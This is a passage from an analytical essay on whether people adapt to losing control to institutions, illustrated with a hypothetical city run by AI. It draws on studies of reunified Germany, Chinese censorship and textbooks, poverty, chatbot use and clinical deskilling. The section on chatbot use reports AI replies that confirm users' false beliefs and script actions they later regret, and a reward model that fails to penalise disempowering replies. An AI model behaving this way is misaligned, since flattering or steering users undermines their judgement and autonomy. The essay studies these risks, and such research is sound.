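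Attempts to repeat related experiments have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* lists a failed 2026 replication by Japanese researchers of effects that Kay and colleagues reported in 2005 from threatening people's faith in their society. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports a study of 567 people that tested whether those who prefer the status quo do more for the environment when protecting it is presented as protecting their way of life. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, discuss a failure to reproduce a classic finding on cognitive dissonance, which Elster also uses to explain sour grapes. None of these studies repeated the speed-limit or inauguration studies, but they are a reason to trust the large and preregistered studies more than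 the small ones, and to be more confident that resistance often falls than about why it does.

### What people would give up to keep control

Resistance can be strong while it lasts, and can harm the people who resist. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments run in Germany and the United States when governments were considering whether to make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. The reactance that mandates provoked could make people less willing to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures, even though the mandate covered neither. In the city, anger about the housing rules could likewise spread to school places and benefits, though residents who need a flat can't easily stop dealing with the system.

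Economists usually measure how much someone values a thing by what she gives up for it. The same method can show how much people value control, which stated intentions and seven-point scales don't. Suppose Ruth receives £100 if a decision turns out well, and she gets such decisions right 60% of the time. She can decide herself or let an AI system decide, and the experimenter varies how often the AI is right.

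| AI system is right | Expected payment if Ruth delegates | Expected payment if she decides | Ruth's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £60 | £60 | decides |
| 65% | £65 | £60 | decides |
| 70% | £70 | £60 | decides |
| 75% | £75 | £60 | delegates |

If she cared only about the expected payment, she would delegate as soon as the AI system was better than she was. Instead, she keeps the decision at 70%, giving up £10 in expected payment, but delegates at 75%, when keeping it would mean giving up £15. In this invented case, making the decision herself is worth between £10 and £15 to her.

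This figure could reflect more than how much Ruth values control. She might think she is right more than 60% of the time, or doubt the figure for the AI system. The experimenter should therefore ask what she believes about both rates and calculate the payments from her answers. She might also dislike risk, which the experimenter could check by offering her plain lotteries with the same chances and prizes. If she is indifferent between two lotteries but prefers one of them when it comes with the right to decide, she values deciding for its own sake. This would give some support to the view that participation is valuable in itself, although wanting something does not prove it is valuable.

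To find out whether reluctance fades, the experimenter would have to repeat the choice over months. Suppose Ruth's price falls from £12 to £2. She may have learned that the AI system is reliable, in which case her new price is better informed. She may have become worse at deciding through lack of practice, so that keeping the decision is now worse for her. Or she may know only what she knew at the start and mind less about giving up the decision. The experimenter could help separate these explanations by telling her the AI system's true record from the beginning and testing her own skill again at the end. The experimenter could then make her take all the decisions herself for a while, much as Elster suggests returning the farm labourer to the countryside. If her price rose back to £12, the earlier fall was probably due to habit.

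Even a careful measurement of this kind would cover only decisions that Ruth makes alone, whereas in the city she gave up one vote among many over rules that apply to everyone. She might pay a lot to choose her own flat and nothing for a say in how the city allocates flats, or the reverse. An experiment more like the handover would have a group decide whether to let an AI system set its rules, and then let members pay to take the power back. If each member hoped that the others would pay, the total paid might understate how much they valued control.

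### Ruth, Callum and Nadia as participants

Everyone in these experiments grew up with institutions run largely by people and was used to making choices. Most of the restrictions were small, and a driver banned from using a phone at the wheel could still influence the government in all the same ways as before. Ruth is much like these participants, but even for her, the experiments only show how attitudes shift around the time of a change, not what she would think after ten years.

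When Callum turns eighteen, thirteen years after the vote, the council has already lost control of the rules. If he wants a say in them, he faces a restriction that looks final from the start, and Laurin's account predicts he will soon want that say less. The experiments don't fit his case neatly, though, because he has never used the influence he would be giving up.

A more useful experiment for Nadia's case would change what seems possible. Laurin and colleagues suggest that people may rationalize a regime that feels permanent and turn against it once they learn that similar regimes have fallen, as during the uprisings in the Middle East around 2011. If a neighbouring city took back control of its housing list, Nadia would learn that her own city might too. On their account, she would start to want a say only if the housing rules already mattered to her. Otherwise, she might be as indifferent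 as the students who rarely drove.

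## Populations raised under institutions they did not choose

The people in these experiments had grown up with the freedoms they lost. Many populations have grown up under a regime, a school curriculum or a censor that other people chose, and economists have measured what they came to want. These populations are the closest real counterparts to Nadia's generation, though none lived under AI-run institutions.

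When people support the system they grew up in, the system may have shaped their views, or the country may have adopted the system because people there already held those views. The best studies therefore compare people who came under different systems for reasons unrelated to their wishes.

### Germany after reunification

After 1945, whether a German family lived under communism or capitalism depended largely on where it happened to be. In 1990 the two halves of the country reunited under the western system. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, compared what East and West Germans wanted from the state after reunification. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* describes two plausible outcomes. East Germans might have turned against state intervention because they had seen the West prosper while their own economy stagnated. Or four decades of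 state provision and indoctrination might have convinced them that state intervention was essential.

East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, and differences in their economic incentives did not explain the gap. The comparison is imperfect, because the two regions already differed in some ways before the division, and many people left for the West before 1961. But the gap was largest among older East Germans, who had lived under communism longest, and regional differences from before the war would not obviously produce that pattern.

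The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, shows the size of the effect most clearly. In some years it asks who should provide for groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to say this was mostly or only the state's job. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the two populations' preferences would take one to two generations to converge completely.

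Convergence has since slowed. In the panel's 2017 round, the gap over provision for the sick was still almost 10 points, having narrowed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate it would take about another century to close. Among Germans born after reunification, those whose parents had lived in the East were more likely to favour state provision, wherever they lived.

Like Nadia, these young Germans never knew the earlier regime, and their views suggest that parents can pass on a preference that an institution created. If Ruth's contemporaries go on caring who sets the housing rules, their children may care too, even if they have never seen a councillor change one. Passing on a preference is probably easier for the German parents, though, because Germans still argue about their welfare state at elections. Nadia's parents would have to pass on a wish that she never had occasion to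 act on.

### Years lived under democracy

Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015), in *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, asked whether people support democracy more the longer they have lived under it. They used 380,000 individual observations from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. They compared people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time, because democracies differ from dictatorships in wealth, history and much else. A recession or a popular president would affect all of these people at once, so it could not explain a difference between them.

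Support for democracy rose with experience of it. About 8.5 more years of democracy made as much difference to a person's support as having secondary rather than only primary education. Popular support therefore needs time to develop in a country that has just become democratic.

*Love for democracy takes time*, Goethe University Frankfurt's announcement of the study, adds that habituation also occurs under dictatorships. Growing support for democracy would be good evidence in its favour if it came from people learning that democracy works, but they may just be getting used to it. If support tends to grow under both kinds of regime, its growth is a poor guide to which is better. The same would go for Nadia's support for the AI system.

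### A change of textbooks

Institutions can also shape preferences on purpose. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new school textbooks, which the government openly intended to influence young people's ideology. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used a survey of about 2,000 Peking University students to examine whether the government succeeded.

Comparing students who had the new books with slightly older students who had the old ones would not be enough. As Yuchtman (2023), one of the researchers, points out in lecture slides, each cohort also grows up in a different social and economic environment. But the provinces did not all switch in the same year, and this allowed the team to separate the books from the times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in officials rises from 60 to 66 between two cohorts in a province that changes its books, and from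 60 to 62 between the same two cohorts in a province that has not yet done so. The second province shows what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the new books is

(66 − 60) − (62 − 60) = 4 points.

The reform often shaped attitudes, though the evidence on behaviour was mixed. An earlier abstract, which the economist Blattman quoted on his blog, lists more trust in government officials, more scepticism about free markets, and changed views on political participation and democracy in China. All the students surveyed had got into one elite university, so the reform may have affected other young people more or less.

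None of these students had to lose a freedom and resign themselves to the loss, so someone like Nadia could plausibly become content in the same way. On Colburn's account, the autonomy of her resulting preference would depend on whether she could still hold it after learning where it came from.

### Free access to censored news

The German and Chinese studies show that institutions shape what people want, but they don't show whether anyone can reverse the effect. The best evidence on reversal is *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019). Chen and Yang gave students in Beijing a way around China's internet censorship, which at the time blocked nine of the world's top 20 news websites. The main blocking system had operated since 2003, when these students were children.

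The experiment began in late 2015 with 1,807 undergraduates from two universities. Chen and Yang set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get past the censorship. They assigned the other 1,476 at random:

- About two-thirds received a good circumvention tool free for 18 months. It was worth $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.
- Two-thirds of those with the tool, also chosen at random, received four months of encouragement to read foreign news.
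- The rest did not receive the tool, though some of them received the same encouragement.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that told students about blocked websites and explained that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each correct answer on four quizzes. They could find the answers within minutes, but only on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

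| | Free access only | Free access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the tool | 55% | about 69% |
| Time on the *New York Times* site during the quizzes, among those who activated the tool | almost none | 5.6 minutes a week |
| Time on the site after the encouragement ended, averaged over everyone offered the tool | almost none | about 3.4 minutes a week |

Access alone therefore had very little effect. Of the students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time, 86% activated it within a week, so they were not simply ignoring free offers. Even among students who actively used the circumvention tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. They mostly used it for sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook.

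The quizzes changed this, though the newsletters did not, and students kept reading after the payments stopped. They read for longer in weeks with more news that Chinese outlets had left out, and they spent more time on Wikipedia, which they were not paid to visit. Their reading came to a few minutes a week, compared with an average of about 13 for paying subscribers in the United States. When the free access ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Including those who planned to buy a different tool, 52% were likely to keep some form of access. Not all of this was demand for news, since nearly 21% of the students given access alone also meant to keep it.

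### Not wanting something and not knowing its value

Before the experiment, most of the students had not bought access to uncensored news, although it was cheap. Chen and Yang explain this as a problem of learning, in which someone who expects little from an unfamiliar option never tries it and so never discovers that she was wrong. An observer could instead have concluded that the students did not want uncensored news.

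Suppose that reading foreign news takes a student 3 units of effort a week. She expects only 2 units of benefit, so she doesn't start, though she would in fact get 6. If a quiz adds a payment worth 2 units, her expected benefit rises to 4 and she begins to read. She then finds that the news itself is worth 6 to her, and she keeps reading after the payment ends. A second student also expects 2 units of benefit from the news, and she is right, so she starts reading for the same payment but stops when it ends. Before the quiz, nobody could have told the two students apart by watching what they did or asking what they wanted.

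Several results support this explanation for at least some of the students:

- *They already knew about the censorship.* Fewer than 1% said that they were unaware of it. They disagreed about how much it hid and whether foreign outlets would add anything.
- *They were probably not too frightened to read.* A payment of $2.50 would hardly have overcome a serious fear of punishment.
- *Their opinion of foreign news rose after they had read some.* They thought it added more to domestic reports, trusted it more, and would pay about a third more for access.
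- *Encouragement without access had no such effect.* This makes it less likely that students were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

Chen and Yang do not rule out other explanations. The students may have formed a habit, or the quizzes may have helped them past a one-time obstacle, such as setting up the tool. But a habit alone would not necessarily have changed what they thought of the outlets.

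Reading the news also changed the students' political views. By the final survey, the encouraged students rated their trust in China's central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than students without exposure, a difference of about 21%. They were less satisfied with the government's performance and more likely to want fundamental change in both the economic and the political system. Across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured, the median encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. This suggests that some of what people absorb from growing up under an institution can be undone, even after many years, although the eight-percentile shift was modest.

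The new opinions were not always more accurate. Encouraged students expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, but it ended at 3,307, and their forecasts of American growth became less accurate. So if Nadia changed her mind after an experience like this, her second opinion would not automatically deserve more weight than her first, though it would at least rest on knowledge of two arrangements instead of one.

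A similar experiment could test Nadia's indifference to the housing rules. A neighbouring city that still ran its own housing could pay her to sit for six months on the panel that reviews its rules, then invite her to stay on without pay. If she stayed, she had probably underestimated how much she would value having a say. There would be much stronger reason to take her indifference at face value if she declined. Elster similarly proposed that people try out alternatives without commitment, but he did not consider paying them. Payment matters because a person who sees no value in an alternative will not volunteer to try it.

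The newsletters' failure suggests that cheaper methods may not work. A school lesson on the old council might correct Nadia's baseline without making her any more interested. Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look", but in his own experiment telling them was not enough until something got them to look. The city also could not rely on a few curious residents to inform everyone else. When one student learned about a censored event, each roommate without access had only about a 12% chance of learning about it from her. With three such roommates, she would inform an average of about 0.36 people, so knowledge that spread only this way would soon die out.

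The students were unusually well educated, and their universities were not typical of China. They could also get the full benefit of a newspaper by reading it alone, whereas Nadia cannot try having some control over her city's rules unless the city restores it.

### What people did not get used to

Poverty is an important exception to the pattern of adaptation described so far, at least for adults who have known something better. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) followed almost 54,000 people in the German panel between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 each year.

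Clark and colleagues compared the same people before and after they became poor, so differences in temperament could not distort the result. An income just below the poverty line lowered life satisfaction by about 0.14 points. An income of half the poverty line lowered it by about 0.35 points, roughly as much as separating from a partner.

Clark and colleagues tested whether people adapt to poverty by estimating the loss of satisfaction in each year of 8,115 first spells of poverty. The loss stayed at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points throughout, whereas it would have shrunk if people had got used to being poor. Women who had been poor for five years or more recovered somewhat, but few spells lasted that long, and the recovery came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor. People who escaped poverty quickly might have been the best at adapting, but leaving them out did not change the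 pattern.

This counts against the idea, which Sen's health surveys helped popularize, that deprived people generally come to report being content. But everyone whose adaptation Clark and colleagues measured had first spent time above the poverty line, which makes them more like Ruth than Nadia. Poor people are also reminded of their poverty every time a bill arrives, while Nadia might go years without anything showing her that the council is powerless.

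#### Consent in public and dissent in private

People may also be less content than they appear. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in 1990 that subordinate groups often pretend to consent in front of the powerful and voice their dissent only among themselves. If he is right, an outsider who judged the opinions of serfs or slaves by their public behaviour would greatly overestimate how much they had adapted.

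Chen and Yang tested for this before their experiment began. They asked some students directly whether they completely trusted China's central government. Other students saw five statements, including one about trusting the government, and reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody could know which ones. Comparing their answers with those of students who saw only the other four statements gave the share who agreed with the one about trust. When asked directly, 68.9% indicated that they did not completely trust the government. The indirect method gave 69.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable.

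These students were therefore hiding little from the survey, although they might have been more careful in front of an official. Their answers also show that many people can distrust a government while giving it little trouble. In Nadia's city, where nobody punishes criticism, silence is more likely to reflect what people think than it was among Scott's subordinate groups. A resident waiting for a flat could still think it unwise to complain about the system that will assign it, so a survey there would benefit from the hidden method too.

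#### Women's suffrage

The campaign for women's suffrage is closer to Nadia's case, because the campaigners wanted something they had never had. No woman in Britain could vote in a parliamentary election when the organised campaign began in the 1860s. The women who joined it had grown up with laws, schools and often families that treated politics as men's business. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893. In Britain, Parliament extended it to many women over thirty in 1918 and to women on the same terms as men in 1928.

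The British women's suffrage movement shows that people born without a form of control can come to want it, but not how often they will. Some women organised against the campaign, and many took no part on either side. Historians also find it easier to identify populations that rebelled than populations that could have rebelled but never thought of it, so the famous cases probably overstate how often people reject the arrangements they were born into.

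### Comparisons and leverage

In each of these cases, other people had what the group lacked. Women who campaigned for the vote could see men voting, often men in their own homes. The poor in Clark's study lived in a country where most people were not poor. The Beijing students could read a foreign newspaper once they had the tool, and they knew of other countries where they might live.

Seeing an alternative does not guarantee discontent. Many East Germans could watch West German television, and Chen and Yang cite Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who found that watching it made them more supportive of the East German regime. People who see an alternative may also decide to leave instead of demanding change at home. In Beijing, 21.1% of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad. The encouraged students were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan this, but no more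 likely to report taking part in protests.

If Nadia's city were the only one that had handed its services over to AI systems, she could make the same kinds of comparison. She could look at the housing panel in the neighbouring city, and she could move to that city. If AI systems ran public institutions everywhere, she could do neither. She would still have history books, and perhaps a sports club or tenants' association whose members make their own rules. These might give her the idea of collective control, but they would not show her that people could run housing for a whole city.

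Nadia's discontent would then depend largely on whether everyone had lost control equally. If a small group of owners or officials could still change the system's rules, she would be in something like the position of the suffragists, able to point to people no wiser than herself and ask why they had a say and she did not. If nobody had a say, she would have no such unfairness to complain about. Universal loss of control could therefore produce less discontent than partial loss, even though it is the greater loss.

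Excluded groups have also often had leverage because their rulers needed their work. Britain relied heavily on women's labour during the First World War, and many women got the vote before the war ended, although historians disagree about how much their work contributed to this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions that run on AI would lose this reason to make concessions.

A lack of leverage could also make Nadia's generation less likely to want control, since Laurin's experiments suggest that people tend to rationalize restrictions that look final. Early victories abroad encouraged the suffragists. If AI ran institutions everywhere, a young woman who began to want a say might find no example of anyone who had regained one, and no strike or boycott that would make the system's operators listen. She might then go through the same process as Ruth, but in a few months instead of fifteen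 years.

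## Observed AI use and surveys of the young

Unlike the populations described so far, people today can hand their decisions to a machine, and many do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in October 2025, and notes that members of the House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to write speeches.

Most of this use gives AI much less control than the handover in the city does. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a difficult email can ignore the answer, while Nadia's family has to live in the flat that the system picks. But chatbot users choose how much to delegate, and researchers can see whether they are pleased with the result and stay pleased.

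### What people hand over to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude over one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort one of three things:

- *The user's picture of reality.* For example, Claude confirms a user's belief that colleagues are conspiring against him.
- *The user's value judgements.* A user asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict without consulting her own values.
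- *The user's actions.* Claude writes a message ending a relationship, and the user sends it unchanged.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does afterwards. One AI model screened out conversations where distortion was hardly a concern, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research.

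| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each kind therefore occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Potential distortion of actions was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the other two levels. People quite often let Claude make a particular decision for them but rarely let it make most of their decisions.

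The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In Anthropic's summary, the rate for legal and government matters is about 3%.

These figures are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels. Two people who each picked a level at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. An error of one level also matters a lot when "moderate" cases are many times more common than "severe" ones.

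Users asked Claude what they should do, or asked it for a script, and usually accepted what it gave them. Claude typically did not pressure them. This resembles Ruth's vote more than manipulation, since she wanted faster decisions and accepted a system that offered them.

#### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

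The rise could come from people delegating more or from a change in who gives feedback and why. Suppose, hypothetically, that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, including 20 with the potential for distortion and 500 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model makes half as many mistakes, users rate only 750 conversations. The same 20 then make up 2.7% instead of 2%, although nobody has changed how much they delegate.

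Sharma and colleagues ruled out the explanation that users had simply moved to more personal subjects, because the rate also rose within the subjects where it was highest. They could not determine which of the other explanations, such as people becoming more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, was right.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

The same ratings show how users felt about these conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the baseline is the share of all rated conversations that got a thumbs up.

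| Distortion of | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

People therefore tended to like the conversations that put their judgement most at risk. They may enjoy hearing that they are right, or be grateful for a clear answer at a bad moment. Sharma and colleagues also say that people may have a robust desire to defer. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them.

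Some users had Claude draft or coach their messages to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to, and regretted sending them. They returned to say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the December sample, signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. The true rate is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

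The low approval in these cases is less informative than it looks, because the researchers treated regret as one sign that an action or value judgement had gone against the user's values, so they were bound to find many unhappy users. The result for reality is more interesting, because users who had come to believe something false, and sometimes acted on it, still approved, and most showed no regret. In Colburn's terms, the explanation for their approval may have been one they could not have accepted if they had known it.

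Both groups were content at first. Those who regretted a message learned that something was wrong when a partner blocked them or an argument got worse. Their regret shows that approval at the time can be a poor predictor of what people think once they see the consequences. It does not show that Nadia would come to regret anything, because she would get no such signal if the system kept giving her what she had asked for.

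Approval also matters because companies use people's ratings to train AI systems. Developers commonly build a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, and train the assistant to score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the model to pick the highest-scoring ones. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the model neither rewarded taking over nor reliably discouraged it. If the city's operators tuned the system on residents' satisfaction, they might have the same problem, since a resident is unlikely to mark a quick decision down because nobody consulted her.

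### What a transcript leaves out

The study covers only one company's product. Other assistants attract different users and behave differently, so their rates could be higher or lower. Two of the study's four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked for that company when they wrote it, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anthropic has acknowledged that AI companies often choose the questions for the analyses they publish, and has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage.

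A more basic difficulty is that Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment relative to a person's situation, whatever its constraints. By their definition, even a prisoner is empowered to the extent that he understands his circumstances and acts on his own values. They chose this definition because they could see only single conversations. Nadia would score as fully empowered if she understood the housing system perfectly, judged it by her own values and acted accordingly, even though the council would still be unable to change a rule. Sharma and colleagues say that the loss of influence Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment measured in their own study.

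The people in the sample were also adults who had learned to write messages and make decisions before they had an AI assistant. When one of them said that a message did not sound like him, he could compare it with how he had written before. A person who had used an assistant for every difficult message since childhood might not notice any difference.

### Losing the skill to take control back

Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where he wants to go. But the loss is disempowering when people need the skill to judge or replace the system that made it unnecessary, as the council would if it wanted to write its own housing rules again.

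The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system's introduction.

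| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

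This was an observational study, however, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many of the colonoscopies under study in the second period as in the first. If the new patients had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, detection would have fallen without any doctor becoming worse at finding them.

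The bottom row of the table fits that explanation too. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points, yet these doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they previously had without it. Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and also lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations.

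A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
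|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group showed a detectable change between the first and last phases. But the trial was small enough to miss a real effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether this kind of AI erodes this kind of skill.

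Even if the Polish decline was real, it may have been a lapse of attention. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Their attention might return within days. The city's problem is more serious, because its officers retired and nobody learned their work. The less experienced doctors in Norway don't show what happens in that case either, since each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

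#### Why wanting control back may not be enough

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, point out that people can have the option to take over a task without being able to do it. They accept that people relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it. But the work still has to be done while people are relearning, and they do it badly. Only people who once had the skill have even this advantage. A retired housing officer could be useful again within months, while Nadia would have to start from nothing.

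Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city makes 5,000 housing decisions a year. The AI system gets 2% of them wrong, while human officers get 10% wrong in their first year, 6% in their second and 3% after that.

| Extra mistakes if people take over | First year | Second year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the handover, with experienced officers | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fifty years later, with new officers | 400 | 200 | 50 |

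In the long run, control has the same drawbacks for the city in both cases. But a councillor who proposed to take it back in Nadia's time would have to defend 600 extra mistakes before the next election, many of which would put families in the wrong flat. Residents who wanted a say could reasonably vote against her. Each year they put it off, fewer people would be left to teach the new officers. An observer might take their votes as evidence that they were happy with the system, when they actually thought it was too late to take back control.

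### When dependence feels like a preference

Margondai and colleagues predict a further stage, in which people no longer experience their dependence as a problem. They call it preference inversion, and it requires three conditions to hold together:

- The person prefers to go on delegating.
- She can no longer do the task to an adequate standard without help.
- She discounts or denies that she has lost anything.

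The last two conditions separate it from sensible delegation. Someone does not meet the definition if she could still do the work, or if she knows exactly what she has given up and thinks it was worth it. A former councillor who used to draft housing rules and no longer can would meet the definition if she insisted that there was never much to the work, but not if she said that she had lost the skill and was glad to be rid of the job.

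Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot reach them, while in preference inversion the obstacle is the person's own lost ability, which she may have let lapse by using something she liked. Like Elster's account, the concept describes people who once had what they lost, so it leaves out those who never had it. Nadia never drafted a housing rule, so she cannot have lost the ability, and if nobody has told her that residents once had a say, she is not denying anything. Extending the definition to people who never learned would make it cover nearly everyone's attitude to nearly every specialised task. Few people could run a water treatment plant, for example, and most are content to leave it to others.

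Nobody has tested preference inversion directly. Margondai and colleagues describe their model as theoretical and in need of empirical validation. Sharma's approval ratings bear only on the first condition, because nobody checked what the users could still do unaided. The colonoscopy studies measured doctors' performance but did not ask whether they had come to prefer working with AI. Margondai and colleagues also cite research on GPS users and essay writers, and describe the overall pattern as "convergent rather than conclusive".

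To test the model properly, researchers would follow people who delegate a task and similar people who do not, and have both groups do it unaided every few months. They would also ask participants whether they wanted to keep delegating and how well they thought they could manage alone. The model predicts that skill holds up for a while and then drops sharply, whereas an ordinary account of forgetting predicts a steady decline. Researchers would have to look at individuals to tell the difference. If ten officers each lost the skill suddenly, but in ten different years, the group's average would fall by a steady tenth each year and hide the sudden losses.

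There is some evidence on prevention, though only over short periods. In earlier experiments described by Margondai and colleagues, people who had to think a problem through for themselves before or while they saw the AI's recommendation relied less on its mistakes, but they found this harder and liked it less. The council could do something similar by having officers decide a sample of housing cases before seeing the system's answer, which would keep up their skill and show how fast it was fading. But if the city let officers or residents vote on the practice, they might well drop it, for the same reason that chatbot users give a thumbs up to an assistant that decides for them.

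### What a poll of young people could show

Surveys seem to offer a more direct way to learn about the successor generation. A single survey, however large, cannot show that people who grow up with AI stop minding it, even if young people accept AI in public decisions more readily than their grandparents do.

#### Age, period and birth year

Suppose a 2026 poll asks people whether they would accept an AI system deciding who gets social housing, and 60% of 20-year-olds, 50% of 40-year-olds and 40% of 60-year-olds say yes. These figures are invented.

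There are at least two explanations. People might become more cautious as they get older, losing half a percentage point of acceptance with each year of age, which would be an age effect. Or each year's newborns might grow up half a point more accepting than the last and stay that way for life, which would be a cohort effect. Both fit the poll exactly, because

birth year = survey year − age,

and everyone in the poll has the same survey year. The 60-year-olds are all 40 years older than the 20-year-olds and were all born 40 years earlier, so nobody can say which fact accounts for the difference. The explanations nevertheless predict different things for 2046.

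| Age | Accept in 2026 | Accept in 2046, if age explains the gap | Accept in 2046, if birth year explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60 | 40% | 40% | 50% |

If the gap is due to age, overall acceptance need not change, because in 2046 the 20-year-olds of 2026 will think as 40-year-olds did before them. If it is due to birth year, their acceptance will still be 60%, and overall acceptance will keep rising as older people die.

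A second poll in 2046 would therefore help. If it found 70%, 60% and 50%, age alone could not be the explanation. But birth year would not be the only one left, because something may have happened between the polls that changed everybody's mind, such as twenty years of reliable service. This is a period effect. If acceptance fell by half a point with each year of age and rose by half a point with each calendar year at every age, the second poll would give the same three figures. In general, for a cohort effect of *k* points per birth year,

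*k* × birth year = *k* × survey year − *k* × age.

A steady cohort effect always looks the same as a period effect combined with an opposite age effect, so more or larger polls of the same kind would not separate them.

#### What repeated surveys would add

Repeated surveys are more useful when attitudes change unevenly. If acceptance rose by ten points at every age in a single year, an event in that year would be the likely cause. If acceptance were sharply higher among people born just after a handover than among those born just before it, and the gap persisted as both groups aged, growing up under the system would be a better explanation. Interviewing the same people each time would also show whether individuals had changed their minds or been replaced by people with different views.

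Comparing places would be better still, as the studies of German reunification and of China's textbooks did. Suppose one city hands its housing over to an AI system in 2030 and another does so in 2050. In 2060, a 25-year-old in the first city has lived under the system all her life, and a 25-year-old in the second for only ten years. Age, birth year and survey year are the same for both, so none of these can explain a difference in their answers. The cities might differ in other ways, which researchers could check by polling both before 2030.

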